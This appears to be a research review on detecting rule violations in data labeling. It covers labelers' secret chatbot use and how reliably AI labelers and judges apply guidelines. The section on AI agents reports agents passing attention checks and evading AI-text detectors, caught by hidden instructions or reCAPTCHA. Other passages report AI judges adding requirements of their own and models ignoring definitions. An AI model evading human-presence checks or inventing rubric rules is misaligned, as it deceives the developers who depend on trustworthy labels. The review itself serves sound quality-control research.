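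These proofs assume that labelers weigh money against effort. A bonus won't help people who believe they are already following the rule, unless the developer tells them what they got wrong. Pay may also affect how often labelers use AI. The registered trial *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* is designed to test this by varying base pay among about 4,000 survey participants.

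### Agreement scores and layered review

When several people already label each item, measuring their agreement takes almost no extra work. A developer can look for labelers who often differ from the majority, or fit a Dawid–Skene model to estimate each person's accuracy. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* suggests such models especially where some labelers perform poorly or may be spamming. With either method, a labeler who correctly follows a rule that most colleagues have misread will look inaccurate.

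Projects often combine several checks and let a person make the final decision. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, describe one such system in detail. They had 415 MTurk workers sort parts of 200 scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". They released the abstracts in four batches of 50 and did the following after each batch:

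1. One researcher labeled ten of the 50 abstracts.
2. The team calculated each worker's accuracy on those ten, how often the worker agreed with the majority, and how often they chose the rare category "other".
3. The researchers inspected the labels of the 30 workers with the most suspicious result on each measure.
4. They barred workers who were consistently wrong or seemed to be spamming.

The researcher therefore labeled a fifth of the abstracts, and 20 workers labeled each one in each of two versions of the task. Even the best way of combining the workers' labels was only 81.5% accurate. The team didn't run the project without monitoring, so we can't tell how much monitoring helped.

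Agreement scores are especially poor at detecting AI use. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one person's labels at a time with a language model's and recalculated the group's agreement. On film ratings, agreement changed so little that the model was statistically equivalent to a person. They could not establish equivalence for labels of political claims, but that doesn't mean agreement scores would have exposed the model there.

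### Timing and interaction logs

Logs of time, keystrokes and browser activity can reveal a skipped step even when the label is right. At 250 words a minute, two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read, so someone who chooses between them in ten seconds hasn't read both. If the guidelines tell labelers to look up doubtful facts, as NVIDIA's did, a labeler whose browser never leaves the task page probably isn't looking them up.

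Logs are less reliable evidence of AI use. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin recorded how 250 people on Prolific and MTurk completed a survey about drones (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged participants as suspected chatbot users if the participants copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the standard survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

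Simpler signals did worse. Frequent tab switching had an F1 score of only 0.545. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases flagged). The number of mouse clicks hardly differed between suspected AI users and others. Suspected users weren't faster, either. Their median time was 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use named unusually fast work as a sign of it.

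Nobody knows which participants used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin wrote their rules after inspecting the same data, so the F1 score measures how well tab switching matches those rules, not how well it detects chatbot use.

The researchers also blocked copy and paste for 51 MTurk workers. At least 27.5% still seemed to have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke data was missing for another 13.7%, possibly because those workers had disabled the logging. The block may have reduced AI use, but many workers still didn't do the task properly.

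Chatbot use is even harder to detect in preference labeling, because the labeler doesn't need to paste anything. Tab switching is also ambiguous, since a labeler who checks facts as instructed will leave the page as often as one who consults a chatbot.

### Checking each rule as the labeler works

*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber, which runs a data-labeling business. The system checks the conversations that labelers write as training data directly against the guidelines, and warns labelers about violations while they are still working.

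RE-AD first breaks the guidelines into separate rules. A language model proposes rules, checks that each contains only one requirement and doesn't overlap with another, and splits or merges those that fail. When the researchers repeated this on the same guidelines, the resulting rules varied by less than 5%. The system then sorts the rules into three tiers and checks each tier differently:

| Tier | Example | Checked by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
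| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting | Each message has 20 to 150 words | Ordinary code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple | The first message includes a greeting | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Subjective | The tone is professional | Gemini 3 Pro, which first gives a brief reason | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

These scores come from an artificial test in which OpenAI models wrote 20 rules and a set of conversations that followed them all, then introduced one violation into each conversation. A precision of 0.40 means three in five warnings about subjective rules were false. The perfect score for formatting is unsurprising because one program was checking another's word counts.

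RE-AD checks each rule separately and in parallel, with a median delay of 2.3 seconds. The researchers also tried giving Gemini 3 Pro all 20 rules at once. This raised F1 on subjective rules to 0.61, perhaps because judging tone requires the context of the other rules, but it took 36.9 seconds. RE-AD's overall score was slightly higher (0.749 against 0.742) only because code is better than a language model at checking formatting. Using code for formatting and a single model for everything else would probably be more accurate than either, but labelers would have to wait longer than with RE-AD.

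During a month of real use, labelers accepted and fixed 82% of the problems that RE-AD flagged. The researchers count the other 18% as false alarms. To avoid wearing labelers out, RE-AD presents its warnings as suggestions they can dismiss.

Malreddy and colleagues call the 82% an operational estimate. They point out that labelers were gaining experience and the software's interface was improving during the same month. They tested only English, and real labelers may make several related mistakes in one conversation. The 82% doesn't measure how many violations RE-AD missed. Some labelers may have dismissed correct suggestions, or accepted wrong ones because that was easier than thinking about them.

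RE-AD can only find violations that are visible in the text. It can't detect whether a labeler looked up a fact, and a conversation secretly written by a chatbot might pass more easily than one written by a person.

### Flagging labels that look wrong

Other methods use models to search a finished dataset for mistakes. Confident learning, the method behind the Cleanlab program, works in three steps:

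1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this until every item has a prediction.
2. For each category, calculate the average probability that the classifier gives to items with that label.
3. Flag an item if the classifier favors a different category and gives it a probability above that category's average.

If the classifier gives items labeled "harmful" an average 80% probability of being harmful, the method flags an item labeled "harmless" when the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being harmful, but not when it gives it 70%. This finds isolated mistakes but not a misreading that most labelers share, because the classifier learns it too.

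Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 newer ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset, and a separate reward model scored the results. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable:

| Treatment of the data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
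| Remove pairs whose label GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs whose label most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the labels of those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep a varied set of prompts, ignoring the labels | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing disputed pairs worked better than reversing them on all four datasets, and a vote of six models worked better than GPT-4o alone. But cleaning often made results worse. On HelpSteer2, eight of the 13 methods produced a lower score than no cleaning.

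A better score after removing labels doesn't prove that those labels were wrong. The method in the last row improved the score on three of the four datasets without using the labels.

### Finding AI use from the labels alone

Undetected AI use by labelers can make an AI look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against the majority choice of five people working without AI. The score rose to 0.79 when the five people had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Majority voting did not remove GPT-4's influence because the suggestions had affected several people in the same way.

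When labelers only choose between options, there is no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead use a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to those of others. It works as follows:

1. The developer has a language model label the items.
2. It groups the items by the model's label.
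3. Within each group, it measures how often a labeler agrees with a colleague about the same item.
4. It subtracts how often the labeler's answer to one item matches the colleague's answer to a different item.

Suppose that, when the model prefers answer A, careful people choose A 70% of the time, and two careful people agree on the same item 75% of the time. Their answers to different items would match by chance 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so each would score 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. Someone who copies the model would always choose A and would match a careful colleague 70% of the time on the same item and on different items, so they would score zero.

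The researchers tested this by replacing some labelers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The results below show the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen real labeler above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Method | Toxic comments | Preference labels | Preference labels, 10th percentile of runs |
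| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene accuracy | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Peer prediction without the model's labels | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Peer prediction with the model's labels | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The advantage is large for preference labels. In the worst runs, the other three methods ranked cheaters above real labelers more than half the time. Having the model label half the items was usually enough to beat ordinary peer prediction.

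The test has several weaknesses. Some of the real labelers may have been cheating too. The researchers conditioned on the same model that the simulated cheaters used, and the test can work less well when the models differ. It can also fail to catch someone who forms an opinion and then combines it with the chatbot's. An honest labeler who agrees with the model will get a low score, and people who share a misreading will get credit for agreeing with each other. The test also requires at least two people to label the same items.

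Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained detectors to tell AI judgments from human ones. Given four judgments at a time, a standard text classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 on HelpSteer2, where each answer receives several scores, but only 0.51 on HelpSteer3's single preference scores. Their own detector also uses features that AI judges tend to favor, such as length and polish. On preference scores, its F1 score was 0.64 with one judgment and 0.85 with 16. Models whose judgments were closer to people's were harder to detect.

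A single preference label contains too little information to accuse a labeler of using AI. A developer who worries about this should ask labelers for several separate scores and examine each labeler's work in bulk.

### AI agents that pass attention checks

Some AI agents can complete a whole task in the browser without a person. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study by political scientist Sean Westwood in which language models passed attention checks almost perfectly. Passing an attention check is now weak evidence that a person was present.

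Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. No single check reliably caught all nine, but three checks together would have caught all 360 runs. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two of the agents every time, a log of attempts to paste text always caught two others, and an instruction hidden from human readers always caught the remaining five.

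The checks may not keep catching agents, because nobody had tuned these agents to avoid them. Cost is unlikely to stop people from using agents, since some can run on a home computer with no fees. The agents' written answers differed from people's much more than their ratings or timing did, which is a good reason to ask labelers for a written explanation.

Software that detects AI-written text may not be enough to tell AI survey responses from human ones. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance on agents that imitated a particular person throughout a survey. Combining several signs of how a respondent behaved raised the average score by 0.14 on the scale used in the peer-prediction table.

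Researchers disagree about how common such agents are. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from MTurk but in at most 1% from every other platform. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6% to 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who were careless or copied a chatbot's answers.

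The lower estimate relies on a detector made by Prolific, which also funded the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, so the few detections outside MTurk might all be false alarms. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector.

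Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human work quality between types of platform mattered several times more than agents or AI assistance. Platforms that recruit their own participants charged more but cost the least per response of acceptable quality. All these figures describe survey participants, and agents may be more or less common among contractors who label data for AI companies.

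### Which method fits which violation?

The table assumes that whoever writes the gold answers, reviews the labels or sets up the rule checks understands the guidelines. The AI column covers correct labels.

| Method | Random clicking | One labeler misreads a rule | Most labelers misread it | Skipped step, correct label | Secret AI use | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random gold items | Yes | Seldom | If many fail the same item | No | No | An answer key and extra tasks |
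| Gold items for each rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | About three items per rule for each labeler |
| Repeated items | Yes | No | No | No | No | About 100 extra labels per person |
| Agreement and fitted accuracy | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No | Several labels per item |
| Timing and activity logs | If the labeler is too fast | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Cheap to collect, but intrusive |
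| Expert review | Yes, but slowly on close pairs | If the sample includes the rule | Yes | No | Seldom | Up to hundreds of checked labels per person |
| Model-based flags | Partly | Sometimes | No | No | No | People to check the flags |
| Rule checks such as RE-AD | In written work | If the text shows it | If the text shows it | No | No | False alarms on subjective rules |
| Peer prediction with a model's labels | Yes | Seldom | No | No | If the developer uses a similar model | Overlapping labels, plus the model's own |
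| Checks for AI agents | No | No | No | No | Agents, but not all chatbot use | Constant updating |

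## Do AI labelers follow instructions better than people?

On the tasks researchers have tested, recent AI models apply written labeling rules about as well as careful people and better than most crowdworkers. But a model that misreads a rule tends to repeat the mistake on every item the rule covers, and a correct label doesn't prove that the model used the rule.

### Models, crowds and careful readers

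The MTurk project in which He and colleagues removed poor workers after each batch also compared the workers' labels with GPT-4's. GPT-4 received the workers' full instructions and matched a biomedical expert's labels 83.6% of the time. The researchers tried 48 ways of cleaning and combining the workers' labels, and the best reached 81.5%. A simple majority vote of all the workers was right less than half the time. Labeling one abstract cost $0.61 with ten runs of GPT-4 and $16.94 with 40 workers.

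When the researchers treated GPT-4 as one more crowd worker, accuracy rose as high as 87.5%, partly because the crowd was better than GPT-4 at recognizing sentences that report findings. But only two of the 16 combinations they tried were more accurate than GPT-4 alone, and a developer without the expert's labels wouldn't have known which two to choose.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is a larger comparison that doesn't use an answer key. It covers 14 yes-or-no labeling tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy, each from a different published political science study, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers, all PhD students, labeled the texts without discussing them, and 13 models labeled the same texts with the same instructions. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for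 perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table omits the oldest model, Mistral-7B, which did worse.

| Tasks | Researchers with each other | Models with researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models had trouble with the same texts as the researchers. On the first seven tasks, they matched a researcher about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, and 66% when those two disagreed.

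Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labeled 20 texts from one task. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did on both groups of tasks. Each task had only about 11 crowdworkers, so the results for any single task are imprecise, but the overall gap is consistent with the 2024 result.

The researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, deciding whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that rise may have come from writing the new rules together and seeing the texts a second time. Neither factor applied to the models, yet several still reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the researchers, so the new wording probably helped. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

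The human benchmark in this study is low because the researchers had no training or practice on the tasks. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions from the published articles, although the main findings held for three studies with their original instructions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a team that developed rules for labeling political statements and reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent labelers who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. A model that matches untrained readers could therefore do much worse than a trained team that has discussed and settled hard cases.

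### Right labels without the rule

A model asked to flag hate speech has already learned something about hate speech in training, so it could ignore the guidelines and still label most examples correctly.

One way to test for this is to change the rule and see whether the labels change. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest and terrorism. As a control, they reworded some definitions without changing their meaning. Depending on the model and concept, a new definition changed 2.9% to 61.0% of labels on average, and a rewording changed 1.4% to 22.2%. A new definition always changed more labels than a rewording, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0.

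These models clearly responded to the written rule, but nobody checked whether the changed labels were right, so the experiment doesn't show that the models applied the rule correctly. It is also a problem that a rewording changed a fifth of the labels when the rule stayed the same.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test by attaching each definition to the wrong name, so that the description of a march might appear under "rally", for example. Mistral-7B followed the new pairing for only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept the original pairing for 21% to 56%. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the new pairing at most 25% of the time. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that fuller instructions made models more accurate at classifying political events but didn't ensure that the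 models applied the rules.

Both models named here are old, and few real guidelines would require labelers to call a march a rally. But developers do reverse their priorities, as OpenAI did between InstructGPT's training and its final evaluations. A model trained on labels from the first stage might keep applying the old priority in the second. When Mishra and colleagues trained two models on human labels, both became more accurate under the original rules. Both also became 5 to 29 percentage points more likely to keep the original pairing of labels and definitions after the definitions had moved.

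### How often AI judges break a rubric

The best measurements come from rubrics, where each criterion is a separate yes-or-no question. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 such questions about AI-written research reports and records of AI coding work. Two groups of people answered every question, and the researchers rechecked the cases where the groups disagreed.

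The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge passes work that meets a criterion and how often it fails work that doesn't. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

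The best models therefore misjudged roughly one criterion in 20 on reports and one in 10 on coding. Newer, stronger models may do better.

The comparison favors people because the final answers used to measure accuracy came from the same two groups of labelers. The groups disagreed on 9.6% of the questions, and one group's answer was counted as correct each time, so their average measured accuracy was 95.2%. It would be the same even if both groups had often made the same mistake, because the researchers didn't recheck answers on which they agreed. The strongest models may already be as accurate as these labelers, whom the researchers had chosen for their accuracy and then trained.

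Peng and colleagues found that judges' main errors were accepting work that met only part of a criterion and adding requirements of their own. In one case, an assistant was told not to reveal a secret key or mention its internal rules. It refused to give the key but cited the internal rule as its reason. An AI judge still passed the assistant on the criterion about not disclosing the rules, apparently because it had refused to give the key. On coding work, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while the other two leading models sometimes overlooked missing steps.

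The researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria for being ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges would probably make more errors on an unedited rubric.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse figures. On its hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 56%, and GPT-5.1 scored 72%. The hard set contains only criteria on which four AI judges had repeatedly disagreed, so these scores don't show how often AI labelers typically violate instructions. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, supplied the reference answers, and people agreed with 85% of a sample drawn from the easy and hard sets. The highest score was 84.8%, by o3, which had helped supply those answers.

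Features unrelated to the guidelines can also affect an AI judge's verdicts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept the description of each level, and the change affected every judge at least somewhat. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. It also cites earlier evidence that judges favor longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing. In Wu's choice-blindness study, most models switched to the other answer when told it was better.

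Putting several coding criteria into one prompt saves money, but it can make these problems worse. When Peng and colleagues combined four or five criteria, every model they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more.

Some rubrics don't determine which answer should win. A rubric might list safety and brevity without ranking them, so a safe but long answer could win or lose. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that simpler judges applied a rule that wasn't in the rubric, such as choosing the answer that wins on the most criteria. A more advanced judge still picked winners without stating the trade-off behind its choice. People also weigh such conflicts differently, but a developer who uses several labelers can see them disagree. A single model may resolve the conflict the same way every time, so the developer may never learn that the rubric has a gap.

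### What people do in a mixed system

Developers can also divide the work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs, far too many for people to check, and trained their main reward models on the 26 million they kept. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model describes each pair and drafts a short guideline for judging it.
2. People label a small set under a strict protocol. They must use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code. They may consult chatbots but may not leave the decision to them.
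3. Several language models label a larger set, guided by similar examples that people have labeled.
4. The researchers train a reward model on the AI labels and test it on the human ones. They then look for new pairs that resemble its mistakes and repeat the process, for eight rounds in all.
5. In the final stage, which involves no people, reward models and language models check the remaining millions of pairs. One of these reward models has learned only from labels that people verified.

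People therefore decide what counts as a good answer in a small sample of pairs, and models extend those decisions to the rest. People also correct the AI-written guidelines for the pairs they label.

To see what each part contributed, the researchers tested variations of a single round. When models alone chose which new pairs to keep, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points. When people chose, it rose by 2.3. A second experiment varied how people worked, starting from a score of 71.0:

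| What labelers had | Gain in score |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also the AI-written guideline and description | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search and other tools | 3.2 |

The labelers used a different set of pairs for each row, which alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The difference between the first two rows could therefore come from the sets, but the gain from the full protocol is too large for that.

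People who only read the two answers seem to have added little beyond what the models did. Most of the benefit of using people came from checking facts and running code, the steps a hurried labeler is most likely to skip. A developer that pays for human labels without making sure these steps happen may gain little over using a model.

The AI-only labels came from a vote among models that are now old, and the researchers did not test newer models under the same protocol, so the experiment doesn't show that only people can do this checking.

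### One misreading, repeated on every item

The strongest reason to keep using several people is that their mistakes differ. Suppose a rule covers a tenth of all items and 20 labelers share the work equally. If one of them always gets the rule wrong, 0.5% of the labels are wrong. If one model labels everything and makes the same mistake, 10% are wrong, all in the same direction. In the experiment with lists and bold text, a reward model became biased when fewer than 1% of the labels were skewed in one direction.

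Asking an AI labeler the same question repeatedly helps only with its random errors. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, because further votes can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

Using several different models should help more. In the same study, the errors of the three leading models overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. If those figures are the proportion of a pair's combined errors that both models made, independent mistakes would have given about 4% and 7%, so the models mostly made different mistakes but shared more than chance would explain.

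*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria it tested. The models may have shared a bias, but random errors in the human labels could produce the same pattern. To find out which, someone has to recheck the items without relying only on another model that has the same bias.

A model's reported confidence is a poor warning that its labels follow a wrong definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave models the wrong definition of toxic language for a dataset. The labels shifted toward that definition, but the models' reported confidence stayed about the same.

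### Can one edit fix it?

Defenders of AI labeling can reply that a model's misreading of an instruction is much easier to find and fix than a person's. To test 1,000 labelers on ten rules, with three gold items per rule, a developer needs 30,000 answers. Testing one model on the same rules takes only 1,000 answers, even with 100 gold items per rule. If the model fails, the developer can rewrite the instruction, run the test again and relabel the whole dataset. With people, it would have to retrain everyone and pay for the work twice.

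Two projects provide evidence that such edits work. Tai and Li reviewed five to ten examples of each common disagreement between a model and the human labels. They asked whether the model had broken a clear rule, the rule was unclear, the human label was wrong, or the researchers had never decided the question. They rewrote only the unclear rules, which reduced the targeted errors on new texts for both sets of instructions they studied. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models revised the instructions with help from experts on selected cases. The revised instructions led to better AI labels than instructions that experts had refined for months.

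But better instructions don't correct every mistake. In tests of nine older models on toxic language, Casanova and colleagues found that definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. The true figure may be higher, because some of those "errors" could be disagreements with wrong human labels, which a model shouldn't be expected to reproduce with any prompt.

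An edit that helps one model can harm another. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. Some of Tai and Li's revisions worked for one model but not another.

A developer that changes a rule should also update any labeled examples in the prompt. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, old examples made models more likely to keep applying the old rules. Updating the examples to match the reassigned definitions doubled Mistral-7B's F1 score on reports of political violence in Pakistan, from 0.37 to 0.74. After updating the examples, the developer should rerun the gold items for every rule, including those it didn't mean to change. It should do the same whenever it switches to a new model.
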